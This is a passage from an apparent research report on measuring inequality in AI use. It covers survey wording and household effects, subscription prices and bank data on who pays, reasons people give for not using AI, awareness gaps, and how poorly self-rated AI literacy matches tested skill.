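
Mixing recall periods can also distort a trend. Rainie and Anderson compared their 65% for May 2026 with 52% in early 2025. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) describes the earlier survey's 500 respondents as adults "who have used" a large language model, with no mention of a week. If the 52% was the share who had ever used one, past-week use in 2025 was lower and has since grown by more than 13 points.

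### One person or the whole household

Some surveys ask whether anyone in the household uses AI. If 30% of adults use it, and each adult's use is independent of the others' in the household, a two-adult household has a 51% chance of containing a user (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). With three adults, the chance is 66%. Larger households are therefore more likely to be counted as using AI, even when every adult has the same chance of using it.

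People who live together tend to resemble each other, which weakens the effect. If p is the share of adults who use AI and r is the correlation between two partners' use, the chance that a couple includes a user is:

1 − (1 − p)² − r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this falls from 51% to about 40%. It would fall to 30% only if partners always did the same thing.

The Census pulse survey of June 2025 asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the previous two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) began its summary by saying that 57% of Americans had used AI tools, but later explained that the adults were reporting on their households. The share was 40.2% where household income was under $25,000 and 76.7% where it was $150,000 or more. Asking about households can exaggerate the gap in individual use if richer households have more adults. In an extreme case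 where every poorer household has one adult, every richer one has two, and each adult's use is independent of the other's, the rate per adult would be 40% in the first group and 1 − √(1 − 0.767), or 52%, in the second. The gap would shrink from more than 36 points to about 12.

The true correction is probably smaller, and household size cannot explain all of the difference between income groups, because Pew asked adults about their own use and still found a 25-point gap between its top and bottom income tiers.

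Questions about household use of AI make the education gap look smaller than it is between individuals, because the survey records the respondent's education but the whole household's use. For example, a retired mechanic who left school early and lives with a granddaughter at university who uses AI counts as a low-education respondent with AI in the household.

### Which income

Household income and personal earnings can put the same person at opposite ends of the scale. A surgeon's partner may earn nothing but live in a household that could easily pay for several AI subscriptions. Household income is therefore the better measure for questions about what people can afford. Personal earnings suit questions about use at work, since they are more closely tied to the person's job. Across all adults, however, earnings are a poor guide to advantage, because the group with no earnings includes students,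 pensioners, carers and the unemployed. Heavy chatbot use among students could hide low use in the rest of that group.

Household size matters here too. A common adjustment divides income by the square root of the number of people in the household, on the reasoning that two people who share a home need less than twice as much money as one. To express the result in terms of a household of three, researchers multiply income by √(3/number of people). For an income of $60,000, this gives:

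One person: $60,000 × √3 = about $103,900

Five people: $60,000 × √(3/5) = about $46,500

Pew's thresholds put the person living alone in the middle-income group and the family of five in the lower-income group. Without the adjustment, they would be in the same group. The bottom group would also contain more people who live alone, many of them older, so part of its low rate of AI use would reflect age.

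### A change of wording at the Census Bureau

The clearest wording effect comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks American firms about current conditions every two weeks. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions".

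The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate had climbed to about 10% under the old question and almost immediately reached 17% under the new one. Allen, who averages over four surveys, puts it at about 18% at the end of the year. Adoption had taken a year to rise by 3.9 points under the old question, so nearly all of the jump must come from firms that were already using AI in marketing, accounts or administration. These firms had correctly answered no to the old question because they did not use AI to produce anything.

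The change did not affect all firms equally. Allen reports that measured adoption rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services such as law and accounting, and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. Those figures imply the following rates:

| | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | about 23% | about 33% |
| Manufacturing | about 5% | about 12% |
| Gap | 18 points | 21 points |
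| Ratio | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The new wording widened the gap in percentage points and nearly halved the ratio. A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce the firm's service, but a factory that writes advertisements with AI is not using it to produce its goods. Wording could have the same effect in surveys of people. A question about using AI "to do your job" might miss a nurse who uses it to rearrange shifts but count a consultant who uses it to write reports.

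Wording does not explain everything, however. The European Union's survey question lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use them for any business purpose. On average, five times as many EU firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the American rate of 7% from early 2025 and projected that about 34% of US firms would say yes to a broader question. The actual figure was half that. They suggest that a list reminds firms of uses that a single general question does not. Two supplements to the American survey, which asked about more technologies or more business functions, found higher rates. The second covers 15 functions, including customer service, marketing and human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

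Size affects the figures for firms even more than those for households. A company with 5,000 employees is far more likely to contain an AI user than a shop with three, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. This is one reason 18% of firms and 41% of workers could both have been using AI at the end of 2025.

### Use that people do not notice

People can report only the AI use they are aware of, and companies increasingly build AI into products people already use. Among Copilot users in the Ipsos survey, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Teams, and 42% had used Copilot directly. Among Meta AI users, 55% had used it in an app such as WhatsApp or Facebook, and only 21% had opened its own site or app.

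These follow-up questions show what people meant when they said they used a product, but they miss anyone who used it without realising, because that person never ticked it. For household devices, Pew first asked whether people had a doorbell, then explained what AI doorbells do and asked whether theirs was one. Of all adults, 18% said yes. Respondents did not have to know beforehand that a doorbell could use AI, although they still had to know what their own could do.

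If people with more education are better at recognising AI, self-reports will exaggerate the education gap in contact with AI. This matters less for chatbots, which people usually have to open and instruct, than for search summaries or automatic suggestions in an email program. This difference is one reason for surveys to count reading AI-written text separately from asking for it.

### Reasons to hide or exaggerate use

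Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can lead people to underreport or overreport AI use. Allen suggests that soon after ChatGPT's release, employees and firms may have been reluctant to report using it because companies were worried about security. More recently, senior managers may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI to be more efficient. No one has measured how large either effect is.

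People may also feel privately uneasy about using AI. In Elon's survey, 39% of users said they sometimes feel that using chatbots is cheating. But only 14% of non-users told Pew that fear of being judged was at least a minor reason for staying away. Most people answer surveys like Pew's online, without an interviewer listening, which should make awkward admissions easier.

Errors in reporting can shrink a gap even if they are equally common in both groups. Let s be the share of users who say they use AI and c the share of non-users who say they do not. Then:

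measured gap = (s + c − 1) × true gap

If 90% of users and 95% of non-users in both groups answer correctly, a true gap of 25 points will be measured as about 21. Errors that differ between groups can instead widen the measured gap. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 40%. If a tenth of the non-users in the first group claim to use AI because their managers expect it, and a tenth of the users in the second group conceal their use because their employer forbids it, the measured rates will be 64% and 36%, a gap of 28 points instead of 20.

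### Checking answers against records

Researchers can test self-reports by asking people to share their chat histories and comparing the two. In Epoch AI's question set *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, users count how many times they messaged a chatbot in the past seven days, which a chat history would also show. The comparison could reveal whether people forget short exchanges, and whether one education group overestimates its use more than another. A difference between groups would matter most here, because an error everyone makes to the same degree distorts comparisons less.

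Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes ChatGPT activity from December 2022 to December 2025 for 5,000 American members of YouGov's panel, all of whom used ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their histories. The records avoid recall errors but cover a selected group. People who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave it up are missing, so the early years show the habits of those who stayed. People with sensitive conversations may have refused to share, and the histories leave out any use of Gemini or a separate work account.

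Platform logs, which are companies' records of how people use their products, are much larger and can cover millions of conversations, with exact times and wording. But Bick and colleagues found that measures of the tasks people do with AI, taken from surveys and from three companies' platform logs, correlated below 0.4, which means one measure accounts for less than 16% of the variation in the other.

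A low correlation between surveys and logs can arise even if workers remember what they do accurately, because surveys usually count people, whereas logs often count conversations. If nine clerks each ask a chatbot to draft one email a week and a programmer asks it for code 91 times, email is the main use for 90% of the people but makes up only 9% of the conversations. Each company's logs also cover only its own customers, and researchers have to guess from the text of a conversation whether it was for work and what task it belonged to. Surveys are better for estimating how many workers use AI for a task, and logs are better for measuring how much of a company's traffic the task generates.

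Logs have two more serious gaps for studying inequality. They leave out non-users, so researchers cannot use them alone to calculate what share of a group uses AI. They also usually lack users' income and education. Researchers can estimate where users live and attach the area's average income, but the heaviest chatbot user in a poor area may be its best-paid resident. A survey that asks permission to link people's answers to their chat histories would solve more of these problems than either source alone, but only for people who agree.

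### A model set of questions

The following questions combine features of the Pew, Epoch AI and Eurostat designs. They take a few minutes to answer and let researchers calculate several measures of use from the same people's answers.

| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| 1. In the past 7 days, have you used any of these AI services, including inside another app? (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Grok, another, none) | Everyone |
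| 2. In the past 7 days, have you read an AI-written summary above search results? (Yes, no, not sure) | Everyone |
| 3. On how many of the past 7 days did you type or speak to an AI service? (0 to 7) | People who named a service in question 1 |
| 4. Was any of this for paid work? For school or study? For anything else? | People who answered 1 or more in question 3 |
| 5. Did you use a free version, one you or your household pays for, or one an employer or school provides? (Choose all that apply) | People who named a service in question 1 |
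| 6. When did you last use an AI service? (In the past 3 months, longer ago, never) | People who named none in question 1 |

No question is asked only of people who have heard of AI. Asking for the exact number of days lets researchers choose different cutoffs, such as five or six days of use. Question 6 identifies who has used AI in the past three months and who has ever used it, and distinguishes people who stopped from those who never started. To study inequality, researchers also need each respondent's age, education, current school enrolment, occupation, personal earnings, household income and the number of people who share that income.

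Proposals to add AI questions to the CPS are attractive because this official employment survey already collects most of that information. But one adult often answers for everyone in the household, and a woman may know her husband's occupation but not whether he asked a chatbot about his back pain. The survey would need to ask each adult the AI questions directly, or at least record who answered so that researchers could compare self-reports with answers given on someone else's behalf.

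The list of services will soon be out of date, and any new list will interrupt the trend. When the wording has to change, surveyors can give a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for one round, then use the difference to link the two series. Pew already splits its sample at random between two forms to divide up its questions about particular chatbots.

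## Access: connections, devices, price and the choice not to use AI

Most Americans who don't use chatbots could open a free one today. The Pew Research Center found in the first half of 2026 that 97% of US adults use the internet, about twice the share who use a chatbot. Access still differs by income, but the gaps in how people connect and whether they pay for a stronger chatbot are much larger than the gap in whether they can get online.

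### Connections and devices

| Household income | Use the internet, 2026 | Have home broadband, 2026 | Have a smartphone but no home broadband, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 91% | 57% | 34% |
| $30,000 to $69,999 | 97% | 77% | 19% |
| $70,000 to $99,999 | 99% | 86% | 10% |
| $100,000 or more | 99% | 92% | 4% |

The smartphone figures come from an earlier Pew Research Center survey. Internet use varies similarly by education, from 93% of people with a high-school education or less to 99% of college graduates.

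Being offline can explain only a small part of the income gap in chatbot use. If 9% of lower-income adults and 1% of upper-income adults are offline, and none of them use chatbots, the gap is about 22 points among people online, compared with 25 among all adults. This difference overstates the effect of being offline, because Pew's lower-income tier includes many people with incomes above $30,000, nearly all of whom are online.

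The broadband gap is larger and has barely changed. In both 2021 and 2026, 57% of adults with household incomes under $30,000 had broadband at home. Many of those without it rely on a phone. Digitunity's *Previously Unpublished Data Highlights Persistent U.S. Computer Ownership Gap in Detail* estimates from Census data for 2023 that one US household in seven either has no computer or depends on a smartphone for internet access.

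A phone is enough to photograph a letter from a landlord and ask a chatbot what it means. Editing a long report, checking a spreadsheet or writing software is much less convenient on a phone, and these are also the kinds of task that paid versions do best. Someone with only a phone may therefore count as a user in every survey and still get less out of AI than someone with a laptop.

### What a subscription adds

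OpenAI's price list for ChatGPT in late 2026 runs from nothing to $500 a month.

| Plan | Monthly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Fewer messages and a narrower choice of models |
| Go | $8 | Unlimited everyday text chats, and higher limits on images, files and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | More models, advanced reasoning, faster replies and priority at busy times |
| Pro 100 | $100 | The "Pro" models and Codex, an agent that writes software |
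| Pro 200 | $200 | The same with more usage |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The most usage, and a mode called Ultrafast |

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* give the prices of the Plus and Pro plans. The Go price is from the spring, when CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* listed it along with the prices of Anthropic's Claude plans, $17 a month for Pro and $100 for Max.

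Subscribers pay for better results and more use. Plus subscribers can choose models that spend longer reasoning about a problem, which helps with planning, coding and other work that takes several steps. They also get more use of deep research, a tool that searches many web pages and writes a report. Agents such as Codex, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions about them, can use up an allowance quickly, which is one reason for the expensive plans. When OpenAI introduced Go, it said it would test adverts in the free and Go versions in the United States and keep Plus and Pro free of them.

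The features that people have to pay for keep changing. For example, OpenAI gives Go users access to a reasoning mode, so people no longer need the $20 plan to get one. The free version may be enough for someone who asks a few questions a week, but the difference between plans matters more to a freelance programmer who wants an agent to work through a large project.

A Plus subscription costs $240 a year. That is 0.8% of a $30,000 household income and 0.15% of a $155,600 income, where Pew's upper-income tier begins for a household of three. Pro 500 costs $6,000 a year, or 20% of the $30,000 income.

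### Who pays

By early 2026, 2% of households that bank with PNC, a large American bank, were paying for a generative AI subscription, according to the April edition of PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026). Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) put the share at about 3% of Bank of America's households, with a median payment of $20. Each bank counted only its own customers, and both warn that their data may not be representative, but CBS News reported PNC's figure as 2% of all US households.

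In February, PNC had divided its households into three equal groups by estimated income:

| Income group | Paying in January 2025 | Paying in January 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.2% | 0.6% | 173% |
| Middle third | 0.5% | 1.3% | 180% |
| Higher third | 1.2% | 3.0% | 153% |

The gap between the top and bottom thirds widened from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points, as PNC says. But the share paying grew faster in the bottom third, so the ratio between the two shares fell slightly. PNC's growth rates imply that it went from about 5.4 to 5. The ratio can't be calculated directly from the shares because the bottom third's starting share, 0.2%, is too imprecise after rounding.

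Upper-income households are about five times as likely as lower-income households to pay for a chatbot. Differences in use explain only part of this gap, because upper-income adults are only 1.6 times as likely to use one. Very roughly, since Pew counts adults and PNC counts households, there is one paying household for every 22 upper-income users and one for every 68 lower-income users. An upper-income user is therefore about three times as likely to pay as a lower-income user.

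Age explains some of this difference. Only 0.5% of PNC's baby-boomer households pay for AI, compared with 2.3% to 2.5% in the younger generations, and retired people often have low incomes. But if boomers made up half of the lower third and a quarter of the higher third, and income itself made no difference, the two groups would differ by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.4.

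Bank of America also found that households with incomes above $125,000 were the most likely to pay. Median spending on AI grew fastest among households earning $75,000 to $125,000, which the institute reads as a sign that AI is spreading beyond the well-off. That doesn't follow, because the median covers only households that already pay. It would rise if they moved to more expensive plans, even if no new household signed up. Michigan Public (2026) misread the same measure, reporting that 10% more households were paying in February than a year before. The 10% was the growth in the median payment, while the number of paying households was 38% above its 2024 average.

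### What bank records leave out

Bank of America excludes spending on corporate cards, so an employee whose firm buys a chatbot licence does not appear as a paying user. If better-paid workers are more likely to get AI from an employer, the bank figures understate the income gap in access to paid tools.

People can buy ChatGPT plans through Apple or Google. Bank of America identifies AI services by merchant name, so it may also miss a subscription that appears on a statement as a payment to Apple. It may likewise miss AI assistants included in bundles, such as office-software subscriptions. People who rely on their phones may be more likely to subscribe through an app store. If so, the banks are missing a larger share of lower-income subscribers.

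PNC estimates income from the money that customers received in their accounts over the past 12 months. A family whose wages go to another bank will look poorer than it is, which tends to blur the difference between income groups. People without a bank account are missing from the data, and few of them are likely to have an AI subscription.

None of these omissions is likely to change the finding that few households pay for AI. Even if the banks missed half of all personal subscriptions, only 4% to 6% of their households would be paying. Among the richest third of PNC's customers, only 3% of households had an AI subscription that the bank could see. Outside work and university, then, the main division in 2026 is still between people who use free chatbots and people who don't use chatbots at all.

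Income will matter more if AI companies raise prices or cut back their free versions. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, told CBS News that AI services are now at their cheapest and that the companies will eventually have to cover their costs.

### Why people say they don't use AI

Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third named not knowing how to use one. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports the shares who called each a major or minor reason: 83% for lack of interest, 79% for worries about personal information, 76% for distrust of the answers and 55% for not knowing how. About two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely.

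None of Pew's five reasons was about money, a device or a connection, so the survey can't show how many people lack access. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of non-users gave having no need for generative AI as their main reason, 14% were not sure how to use it, 9% did not know about it and 7% were worried about privacy or security. That leaves about 6% for all other reasons, including cost and equipment, which is a rough upper limit on the share of European non-users whose main obstacle is access. Some people may have more than one obstacle, though, and those who see no use for a chatbot have no reason to find out what it costs.

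Spain's statistics office, INE, breaks the reasons down by education and income, and lets people give several. Combining its education categories in proportion to their size gives the following shares of non-users:

| Reason | Lower secondary or less | Advanced vocational or university | Household income under €1,400 a month | €4,400 a month or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not necessary | 64% | 70% | 66% | 71% |
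| Did not know how to use it | 51% | 37% | 45% | 42% |
| Did not know it existed | 32% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
| Privacy or security | 42% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

Non-users with less education differ from other non-users much more in whether they know about AI and how to use it than in whether they say they have no need for it. The differences by income are smaller, which suggests that education matters more than income here.

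The less-educated group also contains more non-users, so each reason applies to more of its members overall. Eurostat found that 22% of people with low education and 49% of people with high education had used generative AI, which leaves 78% and 51% who had not. Applying the Spanish reasons to these European rates gives:

Not necessary: 78% × 64% = 50%, against 51% × 70% = 36%

Did not know how: 78% × 51% = 40%, against 51% × 37% = 19%

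The gap between the two education groups would then be 21 points for not knowing how and 14 points for seeing no need. Many people gave both reasons, so the two gaps can't be added together. An analysis of only the most common reason would greatly understate the importance of lack of skill to the education gap.

### Choice or lack of exposure

Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy, describes non-users' answers as those of people who have thought about AI and decided against it. On this view, a low rate of use is not a problem. The worries about privacy and accuracy support his view, because they are reasonable and people with degrees share them. The fact that AI is free to try also supports it.

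Some non-users have never heard of chatbots, so they can't have decided against using them. In Pew's survey, 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. If none of these adults use chatbots, they make up about a third of lower-income non-users (20 out of 59) but only an eighth of upper-income non-users (4 out of 34).

Interest also depends on what people expect to gain. In a Pew survey, 17% of lower-income adults said AI will have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 34% of upper-income adults. Another 27% of the lower-income group were unsure, compared with 11% of the upper-income group. These answers don't show why people expect little from AI. A warehouse worker who expects nothing good from it may be right about its effect on warehouse work, or he may never have seen anyone use a chatbot to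 challenge a parking fine.

Lack of interest in AI may not be permanent, judging by the history of the internet. In 1999, Europeans who were offline often did not want a connection. In the United States, internet use among adults with household incomes under $30,000 rose from 34% in 2000 to 91% in 2026. Many people who saw no use for the internet evidently found one later, although it had also become cheaper and more useful by then.

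People who freely choose not to use AI may face consequences they did not foresee. In CircleID's *Why AI Adoption May Become the Defining Digital Divide*, the broadband consultant Doug Dawson argues that if AI gives its users measurable advantages, people who refuse it will fall behind over time. The strength of this argument depends on the size of those advantages, which may be close to zero for a retired person with no interest in computers.

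An experiment could show how much of non-users' lack of interest comes from inexperience with AI. Researchers would recruit non-users at different income levels and give a random half of them a session with a free chatbot, working on a task they had chosen, such as a job application or a benefits form. Six months later, the researchers would check who was still using it. If the session raised use much more among people on low incomes, inexperience was holding them back. If most people tried the chatbot and then dropped it, they had good reason not to be interested. Giving another random group a paid subscription would test whether price matters.

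Such an experiment would not show much about how work affects AI use, because a single session doesn't change anyone's job. Researchers would need to interview the same non-users every year and see whether those who move into office jobs are more likely to start using AI than similar people who don't. Pew could begin by re-interviewing its February 2026 non-users a year later and asking whether they had started using AI and what had changed.

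## Awareness and understanding of AI

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues put the share of American adults who had heard of AI at 96%, which leaves little room for a gap between income groups. But "awareness" can mean at least four things: having heard of AI in general, having heard of a product such as ChatGPT, recognising AI in everyday services such as email spam filters, or understanding how AI works and how it fails. The last includes knowing, for instance, that a chatbot can invent a court case and describe it convincingly.

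Awareness, understanding and use of AI don't always go together. A retired teacher may have read about AI for years without realising that her email program uses it, and a student may use ChatGPT every day without knowing that it can give false answers.

### How the gap changes with the question

Pew has measured several of these with the same income tiers:

| Measure | Lower income | Upper income | Gap |
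|---|---|---|---|
| Heard at least a little about AI, 2026 | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| Heard a lot about AI, 2026 | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| Heard at least a little about chatbots, 2026 | 79% | 96% | 17 points |
| Heard a lot about chatbots, 2026 | 36% | 59% | 23 points |
| Recognised AI in all six examples, 2022 | 15% | 52% | 37 points |

The gap is widest on the most demanding measure. It is only 5 points on the first measure, partly because both groups are close to 100%. The shares who had heard nothing about chatbots give a different impression, because one (20%) is five times the other (4%).

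Age explains some of the gap between lower- and upper-income adults, but probably not much. About 30% of people aged 65 and over had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with roughly 8% of younger adults. Even if 40% of lower-income adults and only 15% of upper-income adults were 65 or over, a deliberately large difference, age alone would produce a gap of 5 or 6 points. The actual gap is 16 points.

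People also differ in what they mean by "a lot". A programmer who reads about AI every morning may answer "a little" because her colleagues know more, while someone whose friends never mention it may answer "a lot" after seeing a few news reports. If people judge themselves against those around them, their answers understate the gap between groups.

The pattern by education is similar. In June 2025, 60% of people with a postgraduate degree had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of people with a high school education or less, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*.

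General awareness of AI may be levelling off. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, but was only 48% in 2026, although Pew dropped a short introduction to the question that year. Awareness of chatbots is still growing. The share who had heard a lot about them rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

### Recognising AI in everyday services

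Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reported the results of a six-question test given to 11,004 adults in December 2022. Each question listed four things, one of which relied on AI, and a "not sure" option. In one question, 68% correctly chose a fitness tracker over a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter. The hardest question was about email spam filters, and 51% got it right. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% answered all six questions correctly, compared with 14% of people with a high-school diploma or less.

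Counting only perfect scores can make a modest difference look large. If one group had a 90% chance of getting each question right and another had a 72% chance, and the answers were independent of each other, the shares with perfect scores would be:

0.90⁶ = 53%

0.72⁶ = 14%

The strict standard does not create the 39-point gap, even though these figures match the actual ones. If the gap came from an 18-point difference on each question, only about 6% of the less-educated group would have recognised AI in two or fewer of the examples. In fact, 51% did.

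The "not sure" option may somewhat exaggerate the knowledge gap between education groups. Someone who knows three answers and guesses the other three will get 3.75 right on average, while someone who knows just as much but ticks "not sure" for the rest will get 3. Women chose "not sure" more often than men on all six questions. If people with less education also guess less, the test understates their knowledge.

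Whether people recognise AI affects how much contact with it they report. Among those with the highest scores, 44% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those with low scores. Some of this difference must be real, because people who are online more also scored higher. But almost anyone with an email account has a spam filter, so many low scorers were probably using AI without counting it. The same problem affects Pew's 2025 survey, in which 46% of people with postgraduate degrees and 20% of those with a high-school diploma or less said they interacted with AI several times a day.

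### Understanding how AI works and fails

Pew ran its six-question test two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the results show little about how well people understand generative AI. A broader test followed in May 2023, with nine questions on digital topics including AI, passwords and privacy law. IT-Online reported that the 5,101 adults who took it got a median of five right. According to Construction Reporter's *A College Degree May Make It Easier to Grasp the Basics*, nearly 60% of college graduates knew what a deepfake is (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI), compared with 28% of a less-educated group.

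In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of those who use AI every day, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". Knowing when to distrust an answer matters more than knowing the abbreviation. Someone who checks an AI's medical advice with a pharmacist is safer than someone who checks nothing, even if only the second person has heard of an LLM and can define it. Questions about vocabulary may overstate the education gap in practical understanding because they favour people who read about technology.

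It would be more useful to know whether people notice chatbots' mistakes. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and found that 39.5% of chatbot users said they had come across errors or bias in the answers. Some of the others may have used chatbots only for simple requests, but many had probably missed mistakes. The respondents were volunteers recruited online, and 69% were graduates, so the figure isn't reliable for Italians in general.

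### Awareness of algorithms as a form of inequality

Before chatbots, researchers studied whether people knew that algorithms choose the posts, search results and news stories they see. Someone who doesn't know this may mistake a personalised feed for a neutral picture of the day's events, and has no reason to look for the settings that change it.

In *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher investigated whether awareness of algorithms in Norway amounted to "a new reinforced digital divide" (quoted in Grant, 2021). They found clear differences between demographic groups, and poor access is unlikely to be the main reason because Norway is highly digitised. Wang and Boerman (2024) also found evidence of a divide among people who already use AI, where one group had less education and weaker privacy skills than the average user. Both studies found inequality among people who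 were already online, so connecting the rest of the population would not remove it.

### Searches for ChatGPT by county

*The Emerging AI Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2024) uses search data instead of surveys, which depend on what people say about themselves. Daepp and Counts calculated the share of Bing searches in each county that contained "chatgpt" or "chat gpt" between December 2022 and May 2023. The median was 7.7 per 10,000 searches in the tenth of counties with the most college graduates, and 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest.

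They then compared 2,397 counties statistically, taking account of income, unemployment, race, how rural a county was, its mix of industries and which state it was in. Education was the strongest positive predictor. A county one standard deviation above another in its share of graduates had 43% more searches for ChatGPT, relative to all searches. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much counties typically differ from the average.)

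When Daepp and Counts accounted only for income, unemployment and how rural a county was, a county one standard deviation richer had 11% more searches. When they added education, it had 7% fewer. Richer counties evidently searched more because they had more graduates, and higher income by itself did not increase searches. Google data for 198 metropolitan areas gave a similar result for education and showed no clear effect of income once education was included.

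Searching for ChatGPT is only a rough sign of awareness. Some people search because they have just heard of it, while others have bookmarked it and no longer need to search. Daepp and Counts limited their study to the first six months for this reason. They argue that their figures understate the real differences, since people in the most interested areas would have stopped searching first.

A more basic limitation is that counties are not people. Consider two counties with equal populations, one of them a university town:

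| | Graduates | Graduates who search | Others who search | Everyone who searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 20% | 2% | 4% | 3.6% |
| University town | 60% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |

The county with more graduates has twice the rate of searching, but in both counties graduates search less than other people do. In the university town, the people who search most could be students who don't have their degrees yet. Inferring from the county totals that graduates are more aware of ChatGPT would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern between areas also holds between individuals.

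The income result has the same limitation, so it does not show that rich people were less interested in ChatGPT than poor people with the same education.

Surveys of individuals support the county result for education. Vogels (2023), in *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*, reported that 58% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. Daepp and Counts note that in this survey people with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely to have heard of it as people with a high-school education or less. The comparison is harder for income because Pew's gaps between income groups do not separate the effect of income from that of education. Differences in education may account for some of the 23-point income gap in having heard a lot about chatbots.

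### Three ways to measure AI literacy

AI literacy means understanding what AI tools do and being able to use and check them. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate themselves, giving them a test, or watching them carry out a task.

A common self-rating scale, the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples, including "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" and "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency". The second statement is a problem for research on inequality because the answer can reflect a person's occupation more than their skill. A hotel cleaner who understands chatbots well might disagree with it because they don't help her clean rooms.

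Some studies measure understanding of AI with tests that have right and wrong answers. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* used a 31-question test with items such as "What makes AI intelligent?", for which the options ranged from having an artificial brain to acting rationally in pursuit of a goal. Other tests are more practical. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Taiwanese teachers which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct choice was brainstorming designs for a game character. Questions like this can go out of date as products change, a problem Lintner (2024) also raises in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*.

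Performance tasks come closest to real use. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well people outside IT could use AI on the job, make decisions with it and deal with problems. In a US Navy robotics training programme, a task that simulated the job was more informative about applied skill than general tests were. But a task designed for one job can't easily be used to compare people in different jobs, and research on socioeconomic gaps requires such comparisons.

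Self-rating is much cheaper than either alternative, and 13 of the 16 scales in Lintner's review relied on it.

### How well self-ratings match tested skill

The evidence so far suggests that self-ratings of AI literacy match test scores very poorly. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that gave participants both a self-rating scale and a test. The average correlation was 0.055, so self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores.

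| Study | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | 120 | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2025 | 514 | 0.04 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2026 | 2,131 | 0.05 |

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16 that includes zero. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest also reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other, and without that study the average rises to 0.107. But none of the three correlations is high. Zhang and colleagues used a different scale with 288 teachers and found correlations between 0.07 and 0.24 when they compared four areas of self-rated skill with three areas of tested skill.

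Poor tests are unlikely to explain the low correlations. Scores on the tests in the two larger studies correlated at 0.58 and 0.59 with scores on another objective test. In a separate study, a test of generative AI knowledge predicted students' performance on tasks with a chatbot better than their own ratings of their proficiency did.

People seem to report what they have come across more accurately than they judge their own skill. In Pew's 2022 survey, those who said they had heard more about AI generally did better on its six-question test. "How much have you heard?" may therefore be a safer question for comparing groups than "How good are you at this?", though it measures something simpler.

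### When one group is more confident than another

If everyone overrates their skill by the same amount, a self-rating scale still shows the right gap. The trouble comes when groups differ in confidence. With both skill and self-ratings measured in standard deviations, and assuming the same correlation r within each group:

self-rated gap = r × tested gap + difference in confidence

Here, the difference in confidence is how much higher one group rates itself than another group with the same tested skill. Suppose graduates are one standard deviation more skilled than non-graduates, and r is 0.055:

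| Difference in confidence | Self-rated gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.055 in favour of graduates |
| Graduates 0.2 more confident | 0.255 in favour of graduates |
| Non-graduates 0.2 more confident | 0.145 in favour of non-graduates |

In the second case, confidence makes up almost four-fifths of the self-rated gap. In the third, the less skilled group appears more skilled. Even if r were 0.21, the highest of the three correlations in Verí's analysis, a 0.2 advantage in confidence would make up about half of the self-rated gap.

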